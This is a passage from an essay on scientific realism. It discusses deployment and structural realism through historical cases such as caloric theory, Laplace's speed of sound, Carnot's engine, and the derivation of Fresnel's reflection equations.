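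The weakening can go too far in real cases too. Alai has a neat answer to the case of Mendeleev, who predicted new elements from the false law that atomic weight determines chemical properties. Mendeleev needed only the weaker claim that some quantity roughly proportional to atomic weight determines those properties, and we now know that this quantity is atomic number.

Alai's treatment of Kepler's prediction that the Sun rotates is less convincing. He replaces Kepler's sweeping force with the claim that the solar system turns about the Sun's centre as a coherent but non-rigid disc, and says that the Sun's rotation is implicit in this claim. If so, the weaker claim yields the prediction mainly because it already contains the Sun's rotation. It also does little to explain how Kepler could have discovered that rotation.

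### Does evidence support a theory as a whole?

Believing only selected parts of a theory means giving up Boyd's holism, the view that evidence supports a theory as a whole. Laudan warned that the deepest claims, which realists most want to believe, might then go unsupported.

But it is hard to believe that success supports everything in a theory. Alai imagines a version of Newton's theory in which a demigod inside each body attracts the demigods in all the others with the force that Newton's law gives. This version makes the same predictions as Newton's, so if evidence supported theories as wholes, the discovery of Neptune would have been evidence for demigods. A holist could answer that scientists would reject this theory as needlessly complicated. But only the demigods make it needlessly complicated, so the holist is already treating them differently from the rest of the theory.

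Deployment realists also don't have to fall back on the positivist view that evidence supports only claims about what we can observe. Nobody can observe the energy of an electron in an atom, yet Bohr's derivation relied on his claim about energies. Egg quotes Kitcher's advice to judge the hypotheses that scientists "genuinely put to work" instead of whole theories, and such hypotheses can be about unobservables. This approach also gives realists a reason to expect new theories to keep the claims that earlier successes relied on, though they can drop the others.

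Laudan's objection still has some force. He complained that a realist who lets "some unspecified set" of a theory's terms fail to refer has no basis for saying what later theories should keep. Deployment realists can answer him only by specifying the set, but Vickers argues that they can answer historical counterexamples without doing so. In his view, a critic has to find an impressive success, reconstruct its derivation, and show that it relied on a false claim that the success ought to have supported. The realist can reply by showing that the success didn't support that claim, without saying which claims it did support.

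Vickers is right that a realist can answer a particular counterexample by saying only what not to believe. He says, for instance, that Bohr's claim about energies might be replaced by a weaker one, perhaps a claim about structure alone. But a realist who stops there hasn't told Laudan which deep claims survive. To identify those claims, deployment realism needs something closer to Alai's version, which covers what a success supports as well as what it doesn't.

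Believing only Bohr's list of permitted energies inevitably means losing his picture of what an electron does inside an atom, because that picture came from the orbits. Realists who hoped the theory's success would support the picture have to give up that hope.

### What the weakest claims leave out

Peters objects that the weakest sufficient claims leave out what makes a good theory impressive, its ability to account for many different results with a few ideas. His example is the atom. Deriving Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains in water, requires only that matter contain tiny bodies that knock against things. Deriving the fixed proportions in which elements combine requires only that matter have smallest chemical units. Neither derivation requires the mechanical bodies and the chemical units to be the same things. So if we keep only what each derivation needs, we lose the claim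 that one kind of thing, the atom, has all these properties. Yet that claim explains why the atomic theory succeeded in so many fields.

Peters proposes a different method, which starts with a collection of the observable results that a theory gets right. It then adds any theoretical claim that entails more of the collection than scientists needed to construct that claim, and repeats this step until no more claims qualify. In Fresnel's case, the laws of polarisation and the equations for how much light a surface reflects go in first. The claim that light is a transverse wave (one that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel) goes in next, because it unites them.

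Peters's method excludes the ether because the only reason to introduce it was that light obeys wave equations, and it led to no further correct results. It suggested that the measured speed of light should depend on the direction of the apparatus, but experimenters found no such effect. Peters says that if they had found one, realists ought to have believed in the ether. His method therefore doesn't exclude the ether merely because physicists later abandoned it.

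Peters's method has difficulties too. A theoretical claim rarely entails any observable result without auxiliary assumptions, so in practice we would have to assess whole clusters of claims. Peters also admits that nobody has a satisfactory way of measuring a claim's empirical content, which we would need to show that we get more out than we put in. And because his realist believes more, there are more ways for later science to prove that realist wrong. Peters welcomes this, on Popper's principle that a theory should risk refutation. But realists became selective in order to answer objections from the history of science, so they need to know how his method handles cases besides Fresnel's.

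Alai's point that a claim may be essential to one prediction and not to another partly answers Peters. A realist can collect the claims essential to each of a theory's successes, and so believe in both the mechanical bodies and the chemical units. This doesn't establish that the bodies and the units are the same things, but some predictions depend on their being the same. Alai mentions, for another purpose, that the French physicist Jean Perrin obtained the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from Brownian motion, chemistry, electrical theory and other sources. If the chemist's molecules were not the ones that jostle the grains in Brownian motion, there would be no reason to expect the values to agree. So the claim that they are the same is essential to predicting the agreement, and it passes Alai's test.

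This reply works only where a unifying claim makes a prediction of its own. If a claim unifies several successful derivations but adds no new result, Alai's test gives us no reason to believe it. Peters might still accept it if it accounts for more than scientists used to construct it. He thinks the no-miracles argument should explain the success of a theory as a whole, including why so few ideas produced so many results. Vickers and Alai apply the argument to one prediction at a time, which is safer, but they cannot then explain why the same hypothesis appeared repeatedly in successful derivations.

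## Were the successful parts of the caloric and ether theories kept?

Psillos first developed deployment realism using the caloric theory of heat, and he and Kitcher applied it to the ether. Because both theories made novel predictions, the realist has to show that the predictions came from claims that physicists kept.

Lavoisier's version of the caloric theory was the most influential. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, describe his caloric as a weightless, elastic fluid whose particles repel one another but attract ordinary matter. Nothing could create or destroy it. It flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones and made bodies expand by pushing their particles apart. Caloric could also become latent, meaning that it combined with matter and no longer affected a thermometer.

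### The speed of sound

Sound consists of compressions that travel through the air, and they travel faster the more strongly the air resists them. Newton's formula for the speed was

v = √(p/ρ)

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C and normal pressure, p is about 101,300 pascals and ρ about 1.29 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives 280 metres a second. The measured speed is about 331.

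Newton knew that his calculated speed of sound was too low. According to Acoustics Today (2009), he calculated 979 feet a second in the third edition of his *Principia*, then raised it to 1,142 with a specious correction for the size of air particles. He was trying to reconcile the theory with the measurements, so their agreement is not evidence for the correction.

The real mistake was his assumption that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. Sudden compression warms air, and the warmth has no time to escape, because in a thousandth of a second heat spreads through still air by less than a millimetre. Laplace gave two reasons why squeezed air pushes back harder. Its particles are closer together, and latent caloric comes out and raises their temperature. Newton had considered only the first. Laplace concluded that the true speed is Newton's speed multiplied by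 the square root of a ratio. The ratio is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. Its modern value is 1.4, so

280 × √1.4 ≈ 280 × 1.183 ≈ 331 metres a second.

The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell wrote that Laplace published the theorem in 1816, that the result agreed very closely with the best earlier measurements, and that more exact measurements confirmed it. The prediction was not temporally novel, and Laplace was trying to remove a known discrepancy. But he took the ratio from experiments on heat, so he had no constant to adjust to get the right answer.

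We can use modern figures for a kilogram of air to see whether the calculation needed a fluid. Warming the air by one degree takes 718 joules in a closed vessel, but 1,005 joules if the air is free to expand. Laplace would have said that the extra 287 joules became latent caloric in the expanded air. Physicists now say that this energy went into the work of pushing back the air's surroundings.

If we now squeeze the air back to its original volume without letting any heat escape, Laplace would say that the latent caloric becomes sensible again. A modern physicist would say that the squeezing does 287 joules of work on the air. Either way, the air now has 1,005 joules more than it started with, in the same volume, so it is 1,005/718 = 1.4 degrees warmer. At 0 °C, one degree of warming expands air by 1/273, so we have squeezed it by about 1/273 and raised its pressure by 1.4/273. Newton's assumption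 would give a rise of only 1/273. The air therefore resists compression 1.4 times as strongly as he thought, which raises the speed of sound by a factor of √1.4.

Caloric enters the derivation at only one step, which works equally well without it. That step requires only that compression warms the air by a certain amount and that the heat stays in the air. By Vickers's test, Laplace's claim about latent caloric contributed only by entailing this weaker claim, so the successful prediction gives no reason to believe in the fluid. Psillos seems right about this prediction.

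### Mixtures and engines

Psillos made the same claim about two other achievements of the period, the laws of calorimetry and Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. In the PhilArchive summary of his 1994 study, he says that these laws did not depend on heat being a material substance, were approximately true, and can be derived within thermodynamics.

Calorimetry, the measurement of quantities of heat, began with the Scottish chemist Joseph Black. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* explains that Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. The basic rule is that when a hot body and a cold one come together, the cold one gains as much heat as the hot one loses. A kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C settles at 50 °C. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80 degrees,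 so mixing a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram of ice at 0 °C gives two kilograms of water at 0 °C.

A conserved fluid would obey this rule, and so does energy as long as nothing does work on the bodies. The rule fails when something does, as Count Rumford found in the 1790s. He bored cannon with a blunt tool, and the metal kept giving out heat for as long as horses turned it. Thermodynamics kept the rule for mixtures and dropped the general claim that heat is conserved.

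Carnot's theory is a harder case for Psillos. In 1824 Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterwheel. A waterwheel's power depends on the amount of water and how far it falls, and in his analogy an engine's power depends on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature between the hot body and the cold one. His ideal engine is a cylinder of gas that goes through four stages:

1. The gas expands while touching a hot body, and takes in heat at that body's temperature.
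2. It expands further without gaining or losing heat, and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. A piston compresses it while it touches the cold body, and it gives up heat.
4. The piston compresses it further without letting heat escape, until it is back at its first temperature and volume.

The gas does more work in expanding than the piston does in compressing it. The engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Carnot argued that no engine working between the same two temperatures could get more work than his from the same heat. If one did, it could drive his engine backwards and still have work left over. The backward engine would return all the caloric to the hot body, so both bodies would end as they began and the leftover work would have come from nothing.

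Physicists still accept Carnot's conclusion, but his proof relied on the false claim that all the heat that enters an engine leaves it again. An ideal engine that takes 100 joules of heat from a body at 600 kelvin can do 50 joules of work and pass the other 50 to a body at 300 kelvin. Carnot would have expected all 100 to reach the colder body. His argument assumed that heat is conserved, as people expected a substance to be, although one could believe that heat is conserved without believing that it is a fluid.

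A deployment realist can still find a weaker claim that is enough for Carnot's conclusion. Carnot assumed that heat is conserved and that work can't come from nothing. Together these assumptions entail that no engine can keep doing work by drawing heat from a single body, because it would have to give all the heat back and its work would have no source. This weaker claim is true, and it later became a standard form of the second law of thermodynamics. It rules out Carnot's imaginary pair of engines, which would do work while drawing heat only from the cold body.

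But this replaces two premises with something they jointly entail. Vickers did not allow that, because repeating the move can reduce any derivation to its conclusion. Forbidding it here seems too strict, since the replacement is an informative general law. Realists who allow it need another way to stop premises from being weakened too far.

This matters a good deal because Carnot's theory led to an impressive novel prediction. In 1849 James Thomson, still treating heat as conserved, used the theory to infer that each atmosphere of pressure lowers the freezing point of water by about 0.0075 degrees. His brother William soon measured an effect very close to that size.

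### Chang's reply

Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the caloric theory's successes, and that caloric is therefore still a good example for Laudan.

Many of the theory's explanations support him. Caloric theorists used the repulsion between caloric particles to explain why bodies expand, why gases press on their containers and why heat spreads. According to Whewell, Laplace pictured every particle of a body as surrounded by caloric that it had attracted. Whewell thought this hypothesis depended entirely on heat being material, and he quoted André-Marie Ampère's remark that attributing such a repulsive force to heat would be contradictory if heat consisted of vibrations. Lavoisier's chemistry needed caloric too, as Chang (2010) also says in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. Lavoisier thought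 oxygen gas was full of caloric, which escaped as heat during burning.

Chang and Psillos are partly counting different successes. Psillos needs to account only for novel predictions, while most of the explanations that required a fluid were of facts already known. The explanations that relied most on the fluid also gave it little new support. Whewell complained that Laplace had to change his hypothesis to include latent heat and got no new confirmation from doing so. Votsis and Schurz call Black's explanation of latent heat ad hoc because he simply postulated that caloric combines with water in a way that a thermometer can't detect.

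Other results did not depend on the fluid. Lecture notes from NYU describe a derivation of the law of heat conduction that gives the same answer whether heat is a quantity of caloric or the *vis viva* (mass times the square of speed) of vibrating molecules. Philosophers dispute whether Black and Lavoisier believed in the fluid, and *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* (Cañas 2025) argues that ordinary standards of historical scholarship can settle the question. But the calculation of the speed of sound depends on the same premises whatever its author believed.

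Votsis and Schurz report Chang's other complaint, that physicists kept only claims at the level of the phenomena, which an anti-realist can accept. The speed of sound example fits this complaint rather well, since anyone with a thermometer can find that compressed air gets warmer. The same goes for the temperatures of mixtures and the freezing point of water under pressure. Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism limits belief to what theories say about observable things, could believe all of these claims.

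Votsis and Schurz reply that Chang does not discuss their main example, the expansion of heated bodies. In the caloric theory, more heat means a stronger repulsive force inside the body, and so a larger volume. In the kinetic theory, in which heat is the energy of moving particles, more heat means a higher internal pressure, and so a larger volume. They conclude that the caloric theory was right about the structure of the process but wrong about what heat is. That is true, but the middle step the theories share is only that something inside the body pushes outwards harder, which we might have guessed from the expansion itself.

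So Psillos can probably stop caloric from being a counterexample, with some difficulty over Carnot, but the case does little to show that success leads scientists to the truth about unobservables. Chang also argues that a claim's survival does not show that it is true. For example, Carnot and the Thomsons successfully used the false claim that heat is conserved, which they kept from Lavoisier's generation.

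### Did "ether" refer to anything?

Psillos could allow that "caloric" referred to nothing, because he thought the theory's predictions didn't depend on such a fluid existing. According to Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), however, Psillos accepts that the ether, understood as a structure that carries light waves, was crucial to the success of nineteenth-century optics. If no such structure exists, an essential part of a successful theory was false, so Psillos needed "ether" to refer to something. He was not the first realist to argue that it did.

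Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg proposed in 1982 that reference should "follow causal role". The ether's role was to carry light. Physicists now give that role to the electromagnetic field, so a realist may say that "ether" referred to the field all along. The proposal has the same weakness as Putnam's causal theory, which is that hardly any term can fail to refer. If "phlogiston" means whatever is responsible for burning, it refers to oxygen, even though burning bodies take up oxygen and were supposed to give off phlogiston.

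Hardin and Rosenberg also attacked Laudan's premise that a theory can't be approximately true if its central terms fail to refer. They argued that nothing in modern genetics is quite like Mendel's gene, but geneticists still regard his theory as approximately true. Stanford answers that even if they are right about Mendel, few of the theories on Laudan's list look approximately true in light of their successors. Modern chemists, for example, do not think the phlogiston theory was nearly right.

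Kitcher's solution was to let different uses of the same term refer to different things. Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". When he meant air with the phlogiston removed, the term referred to nothing. When he meant the gas that had made his breathing feel light and easy, it referred to oxygen, and what he said about it could be true. Similarly, Fresnel's "light wave" referred to nothing when he meant an oscillation of ether molecules, but to electromagnetic waves when he meant light, whatever light might turn out to be.

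This is a sensible account of how people with a false theory can say true things. It lets us read Priestley's report of breathing the gas as a report about something real. But his term refers only when he picks out the gas without relying on the phlogiston theory, so the fact that it refers doesn't count in the theory's favor.

Psillos wanted reference to depend partly on how the theory described the entity. On his view, a term refers to an entity only if the entity causes the phenomena for which scientists introduced the term and also fits the term's core causal description, which contains the properties the entity would need to play its role in the theory. The core description of phlogiston included leaving bodies when they burned. Nothing involved in burning fits that description, so "phlogiston" doesn't refer. The ether had to be a structure through which light waves travel, and Psillos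 says that the electromagnetic field fits this description. Physicists also believed that the ether was mechanical, but in his view it could have carried light without being mechanical, so their mistake did not prevent "ether" from referring.

One worry is that a realist can choose the core description after seeing which properties survived. Stanford notices "more than a whiff of ad hoc-ery" in the proposal. If the core description of "caloric" is whatever passes from hot bodies to cold ones and makes things expand, then "caloric" refers to energy, and the fluid was a mistaken detail. We could even rescue "phlogiston" by defining it as what metals lose when they turn into a calx, because metals lose electrons when they combine with oxygen. Psillos can answer that his descriptions are the ones that mattered to the old explanations. But physicists in the 1880s would not have agreed that the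 ether's mechanical nature was a detail. In an 1887 note reproduced in MacTutor's *Thomson on "ether"*, William Thomson describes the Sun's light and heat as wave motion passing through "a material".

Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suggests that accidents of vocabulary have misled philosophers here, since a word can survive a radical change of theory or be dropped despite continuity. He imagines that physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". We might then say that Einstein discovered that the ether has no state of rest, much as we say that Rutherford discovered that the atom has a nucleus, though nothing about light would be different.

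"Caloric" would be harder to keep because it played two roles that no single quantity plays. In calorimetry, it behaves like energy. In Carnot's ideal engine, the quantity that passes unchanged from the hot body to the cold one is entropy, the heat divided by the temperature. In the example above, it is 100/600 on the way in and 50/300 on the way out, both equal to one-sixth of a joule per kelvin. Kitcher could say that different uses of "caloric" referred to different quantities, but neither quantity is a fluid.

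### The trust objection

Stanford's main objection to these theories of reference is that they don't give us reason to believe what present theories say about electrons and genes, as realists want us to. If past terms referred even though the theories were badly wrong about the things they referred to, then our own terms may refer while our theories are just as wrong. He calls this the "trust" argument. Realists would gain little from knowing that "gene" refers to some cause of heredity if most of what biologists say about genes were false.

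The objection seems decisive against Hardin and Rosenberg, and against Kitcher's account of reference taken alone. Kitcher argues separately that the parts of old theories responsible for their successes were true. But as Stanford points out, that argument requires some terms to refer even when scientists fixed their reference by a theoretical description, and on Kitcher's account, terms used this way tend not to refer.

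Kitcher also compares the realist to an author who is confident about each main claim in her book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. Stanford replies that theories like the caloric theory were wrong in their principal thesis, which is much worse than a mistake somewhere. He is surely right about caloric, since its principal thesis was that heat is a fluid. The wave theory of light is a less clear case. It was largely right if its principal thesis was just that light consists of waves, but not if the thesis was that light consists of waves in a mechanical medium.

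The trust argument has less force against Psillos, whose account requires at least part of the old description to be true. Stanford also argues against him that leading scientists, including Maxwell, misjudged which properties belonged to the core, so we may be misjudging our own theories too. If Stanford is right, we may be unable to identify a theory's true parts in advance, but the ether theories could still have had some.

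A realist can also accept the trust argument and say that the appeal to reference was meant only to answer Laudan's premise about central terms. The reason to trust a theory then has to come from the particular claims responsible for its successes.

For the ether, those claims do not seem to include a medium. Fresnel's calculation of the bright spot added up waves that arrive in and out of step, and never used the density or stiffness of anything. Maxwell did use a mechanical ether when he first calculated the speed of his electromagnetic waves, in a paper of 1861–62. He imagined space full of tiny elastic spinning cells with small particles rolling between them. By 1865 he could obtain the speed from his equations without the cells. In modern notation it is

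c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that physicists can find from electrical and magnetic measurements. The result depends on the claim that changing electric fields produce magnetic fields and changing magnetic fields produce electric ones, even in empty space. Maxwell still believed in a medium, but the calculation doesn't require one. Psillos may therefore have conceded too much in calling the ether crucial, and Kitcher's view that it was presuppositional fits these two predictions better.

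More also survives from the ether theories than from caloric. Fresnel and Maxwell were wrong to think that light was an oscillation of the ether, but they were right about how it oscillates. Physicists still believe that light oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel, that green light oscillates nearly 600 million million times a second, and that light carries energy across empty space at a finite speed. Nobody can observe these oscillations with unaided senses, so van Fraassen would have no reason to believe in them.

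## What does structural realism say is kept when theories change?

Fresnel was right about how light oscillates but wrong about what oscillates, and structural realists think this is typical. In their view, successful theories tend to get the relations between things right, usually in their equations, and scientists keep those relations even when they change their minds about what the things are.

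### Poincaré and Duhem

The French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré gave an early version of the argument at a physics congress in Paris in 1900. French critics had been talking about the "bankruptcy of science" since the 1890s. Poincaré described a member of the public who sees scientists abandon one theory after another, expects them to abandon today's theories too, and decides that theories are worthless. He replied that Fresnel's theory predicted the behaviour of light as well after Maxwell as before, because its equations were still true.

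Poincaré thought the equations stayed true, not just useful, because they express real relations between real objects. We picture those objects as a moving ether or an electric current, but in his view we can only ever know the relations between them, not the objects themselves. He conceded to the critic that the pictures don't last, but denied that anything important is lost with them.

Duhem divided theories in a similar way. The representative part of a theory orders many experimental laws by deriving them from a few principles. The explanatory part describes a hidden reality supposed to lie behind those laws. *Beyond Structural Realism* (Newman 2006) quotes Duhem's verdict that the first kind of work is "lasting and fruitful" and the second "perishable and sterile".

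Duhem also thought that as a theory becomes more complete, we increasingly suspect that its ordering of the laws matches real relations among things. He called such an ordering a natural classification. Newman reads this as a remark about psychology, because Duhem wrote of what we "suspect" and "feel" and offered no argument that the suspicion is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) cites several philosophers, including Worrall, who read Duhem as a kind of structural realist, but adds that some passages suit an instrumentalist reading better. On either reading, he divided theories in about the same place as structural realists do now.

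### Worrall's argument

Worrall revived Poincaré's view in 1989 because he thought the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic meta-induction both had force. To respect both, a realist has to find something that scientists kept and that explains why the old theory worked. Physicists kept the correct predictions of Fresnel's theory, but those are what needs explaining. The truth of the whole theory would explain them, but physicists did not keep all of it. Worrall proposed that they had kept more than the predictions but less than the whole theory, and that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content". On this view, Fresnel misunderstood the nature of light, but his theory succeeded because he was right about light's structure.

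Worrall's claim is about what we can know. Other philosophers have since turned it into a claim about what exists, known as ontic structural realism.

Deployment realists have to examine each derivation to find out which claims it needed. Worrall's proposal is more general, since it identifies a kind of claim that we should expect to survive. Knowing this would be a considerable advantage, if the kind is clear enough to recognise.

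### Fresnel's equations

Worrall's main example, like Poincaré's, is light striking a transparent material such as glass. Some of the light reflects off the surface and the rest goes in.

When light passes from air into glass, it follows Snell's law, sin i = n sin r. Here i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line at right angles to the surface, and r is the angle between that line and the ray inside the glass. The refractive index of the glass, n, is the ratio of the speed of light in air to its speed in the glass.

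Light vibrates at right angles to its path, so we can split any vibration into two parts. One part lies in the plane that contains the incoming ray and the line, and the other goes straight across that plane. For each part, let R be the amplitude (the size of the vibration) of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave, and T the same ratio for the wave that enters the glass. For the vibration across the plane, Fresnel's equations are

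R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

T = 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r)

and for the vibration in the plane they are

R = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

T = 2 sin r cos i / [sin(i + r) cos(i − r)]

The two equations for R are Fresnel's sine law and tangent law. The minus sign in the sine law means that the reflected wave comes back upside down. The energy of a wave depends on the square of its amplitude, so R² is the fraction of the energy that the surface reflects.

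Take glass with n = 1.5 and light that meets it head on. Both angles are then zero and the sine law gives 0/0, but we can work out what happens as the angles shrink. The sines of small angles are nearly equal to the angles themselves, so i is about 1.5r and

R ≈ −(1.5r − r) / (1.5r + r) = −0.5/2.5 = −0.2

The glass therefore reflects 0.2² = 0.04, or 4%, of the light. This is why we can see a faint image of ourselves in a window.

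When i and r add up to 90°, the tangent of their sum is infinite, so R = 0 for the vibration in the plane and the surface reflects none of it. At this angle sin r equals cos i, and Snell's law becomes tan i = n. For n = 1.5 this gives i ≈ 56.3° and r ≈ 33.7°. The sine law gives R ≈ −0.385 at the same angle, so the glass still reflects about 15% of the light vibrating across the plane, and all the reflected light vibrates in that direction.

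Physicists already knew about this angle. In *On the Laws Which Regulate the Polarisation of Light by Reflexion* (1815), the Scottish physicist David Brewster compared many measurements and reported that the angle's tangent equals the refractive index. His later *On the Law of the Partial Polarization of Light by Reflexion* gives the angle for glass as 56° 45′, which corresponds to an index of about 1.525. Fresnel's equations explained Brewster's law but did not predict it in advance.

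The equations did better with light that strikes the surface from inside the glass. Beyond an angle of about 42°, Snell's law would require sin r to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle, and all the light stays in the glass. Fresnel's formulas for R then give complex numbers (which involve the square root of −1) whose size is exactly 1. He took the size to mean that all the light comes back, and guessed that the rest of the number described a shift in the timing of the wave. Since the shift differs between the two vibrations, he could calculate the angles at which a few such reflections would put them a quarter of a wave out of step, which makes the light vibrate in a circle. Experiments confirmed the results. Fresnel had known for several years that total reflection alters polarised light, but he got the amounts from the equations, in a range where he had no mechanical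 picture.

### Two routes to the same equations

Fresnel derived his equations more than once. According to Whewell, he used the laws for collisions between elastic bodies in 1821, and Arago's experiments agreed with the result. His 1823 derivation was simpler. *Fresnel's Formula*, a chapter based on E. T. Whittaker's history of the ether, sets out its assumptions. Fresnel assumed that the ether is denser where light travels more slowly, so the ether in glass is n² times as dense as that outside. He then imposed two conditions at the surface.

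The first condition is that energy is conserved. A wave carries energy at a rate proportional to the density of the ether, the speed of the wave and the square of the amplitude. Inside the glass the density is n² times as great and the speed is 1/n as great, which leaves a factor of n. The cosines in the equation below allow for the slant of the beams. For the vibration across the plane,

cos i (1 − R²) = n cos r T²

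The second condition is that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together along it, neither side sliding over the other. Just outside, the incoming and reflected vibrations add up, so

1 + R = T

Dividing the energy equation by this one gives

cos i (1 − R) = n cos r T

and the last two equations together give

R = (cos i − n cos r) / (cos i + n cos r)

Replacing n by sin i / sin r turns this into the sine law.

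In Maxwell's theory, light consists of electric and magnetic fields. *The Laws of Reflection, Refraction, and Relative Amplitudes* (Neuenschwander 2026) derives the same laws from how those fields behave at a boundary. If the surface carries no electric charge or current, Maxwell's equations require the part of the electric field along the surface to be the same on both sides. An electric field that vibrates across the plane lies entirely along the surface, so 1 + R = T, where R and T are now ratios of electric fields.

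For a material like glass, the part of the magnetic field along the surface must also match. The magnetic field of a wave is proportional to n times its electric field, and its part along the surface brings in a cosine. In the reflected wave, which travels away from the surface, this part points the opposite way. So

cos i (1 − R) = n cos r T

These are the two equations that Fresnel solved. Multiplying them together gives back his energy equation, so the fields obey that as well. For the vibration in the plane, the electric and magnetic conditions swap, and the result is the tangent law.

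Maxwell did not do this derivation himself. George Francis FitzGerald began *On the electromagnetic theory of the reflection and refraction of light* (1880) by noting that Maxwell had left the subject "untouched". The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already derived Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's principles in 1875.

Fresnel's derivation partly relied on the ether, because he used its density. Poisson had not needed the density when he derived the bright spot from Fresnel's theory of diffraction. But the density mattered only because it put a factor of n into the energy equation, and Maxwell's theory has the same factor for a different reason. By Vickers's test, the success supports the weaker claim about how much energy a wave carries, not the claim that a dense ether exists.

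The vibration in the plane even counts against the ether. Fresnel's equations imply that the part of this vibration at right angles to the surface is n² times as large just outside the glass as just inside, or 2.25 times for an index of 1.5. An ordinary elastic solid could not move like that without tearing apart or overlapping at the surface. *Fresnel's Formula* concludes that Fresnel's "displacement" could not have been the displacement of such a solid. When the English mathematician George Green calculated in the 1830s how waves in a true elastic solid would behave, he recovered the sine law but not the tangent law. In Maxwell's theory the electric field does jump by a factor of n² at the surface, but this doesn't require any material to tear.

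So Fresnel's equations describe the electromagnetic field better than they describe the ether he had in mind. That is good evidence for Poincaré and Worrall, since it is hard to credit the equations' success to Fresnel's beliefs about the nature of light when the two conflicted. According to *Fresnel's Formula*, he worked backwards from the known properties of light and never specified a medium that would produce them, which may be why the equations survived.

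Even here, the equations survived only as a special case. Neuenschwander's version includes the magnetic permeability of each material, which measures how the material responds to a magnetic field, and Fresnel's equations follow only if the two permeabilities are equal. They are very nearly equal for air, glass and water, but not for strongly magnetic materials.

### When old equations return only as a limit

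Worrall admitted that it is unusual for equations to survive as nearly intact as Fresnel's did. More often the old equations return only as a limiting case, nearly correct under special conditions, as Newton's formula for momentum, mv, does in relativity. We can write the relativistic formula as a series,

p = mv (1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + …)

where p is momentum, m is mass, v is speed and c is the speed of light. Newton's formula is the first term, and the others grow quickly as v approaches c.

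| Speed | Relativistic momentum divided by Newtonian momentum |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the speed of light | 1.005 |
| Half the speed of light | 1.15 |
| Nine-tenths of the speed of light | 2.29 |
| 99% of the speed of light | 7.09 |

Laudan objected that agreement between equations in a limit does not preserve an ontology, or account of what exists. In Newton's physics, two events are simultaneous for everyone or for no one. In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about this and both be right. For slow bodies, the two theories give nearly the same numbers, but they still contradict each other about the nature of time, so the limit does not help a realist show that Newton was nearly right about it.

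The structural realist can accept all of this. Laudan objects to inferring from the survival of an equation that the things it described have survived too. Worrall doesn't make that inference, and he expects scientists to change their minds about what exists.

But limits cause a difficulty, because the structure that survives is only approximate. According to relativity, Newton's formula is wrong at every speed above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that finding structure shared by two theories is much easier than defining approximate truth, and the table shows why. We can calculate how much two equations differ, but nobody knows how to measure how much an ether differs from a field.

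However, two equations can give nearly the same numbers over some range and still describe different structures. In Newton's physics, speeds add. If a spaceship moves at 0.6c, where c is the speed of light, and fires a probe forwards at 0.6c, the probe moves at 1.2c. In relativity the combined speed of u and v is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), so the probe moves at about 0.88c, and no combination of speeds below c reaches c. Someone who believed in the structure of Newtonian mechanics in 1900 would have believed that speed has no upper limit, which is more than a small numerical error. The structural realist therefore has to limit belief to the range in which scientists have tested the equations, or accept that structure can be overthrown too.

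A theory may also survive as a limit too easily. Scientists usually expect a new theory to reproduce the successes of the old one, so its equations have to give similar numbers wherever the old ones worked. Ptolemy had each planet move round an off-centre circle, at a rate that would look steady from another off-centre point. Applied to the path of Mars round the Sun, this scheme agrees with Kepler's ellipse to within about eight minutes of arc, and the agreement improves as the ellipse gets closer to a circle. Few realists would conclude that Ptolemy discovered the structure of planetary motion. Stemeroff (2022) argues that when structure is retained, there must be some sense in which both theories accurately represent the same reality. Otherwise we could dismiss the retention, in a phrase he takes from Psillos, as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

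This worry has more force in some cases than in others. Niels Bohr used agreement with classical physics, which he called the correspondence principle, as a guide when constructing quantum theory, so it is not very surprising that the classical equations came out again. Maxwell, by contrast, was trying to account for electricity and magnetism. He did not build Fresnel's laws of reflection into his equations or even derive them. Lorentz later derived them from Maxwell's equations. The best explanation seems to be that Fresnel and Maxwell had described some of the same relations. The optical case is therefore much better evidence for structural realism than the more common limiting cases, and we should be careful about generalising from it.

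### Structure outside physics

Newman points out that most sciences do not express their laws in equations as neat as those of physics. If structure means only equations, structural realism does not apply to much of biology or geology.

Structure can also be a pattern of classification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phlogiston theory as an example. Stahl's followers held that burning, breathing and the conversion of a metal to a calx are all the same kind of process, which gives off phlogiston, and that smelting is the reverse. Lavoisier agreed with this grouping but thought that the process took in oxygen. Chemists could also reinterpret in Lavoisier's terms the phlogiston theorists' tables of affinity, which ranked substances by how readily they combine. Finding these patterns was an achievement that did not depend on phlogiston's existence. But the more loosely "structure"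 is defined, the easier it is to find some structure that has survived.

Stanford supports the point with an equation from biology. Francis Galton, the English statistician, published a statement of his ancestral law in 1897. He thought that every ancestor contributes directly to a child's hereditary material, or "stirp". Under the law, the parents together supply a half, the grandparents a quarter, the great-grandparents an eighth, and so on, so the fractions add up to one. He arrived at the law partly from measurements of human height. When he tested it on the coat colours of a pedigree of Basset hounds, his calculated number of three-coloured dogs was within about 1% of the actual number.

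Modern genetics gives quite different shares:

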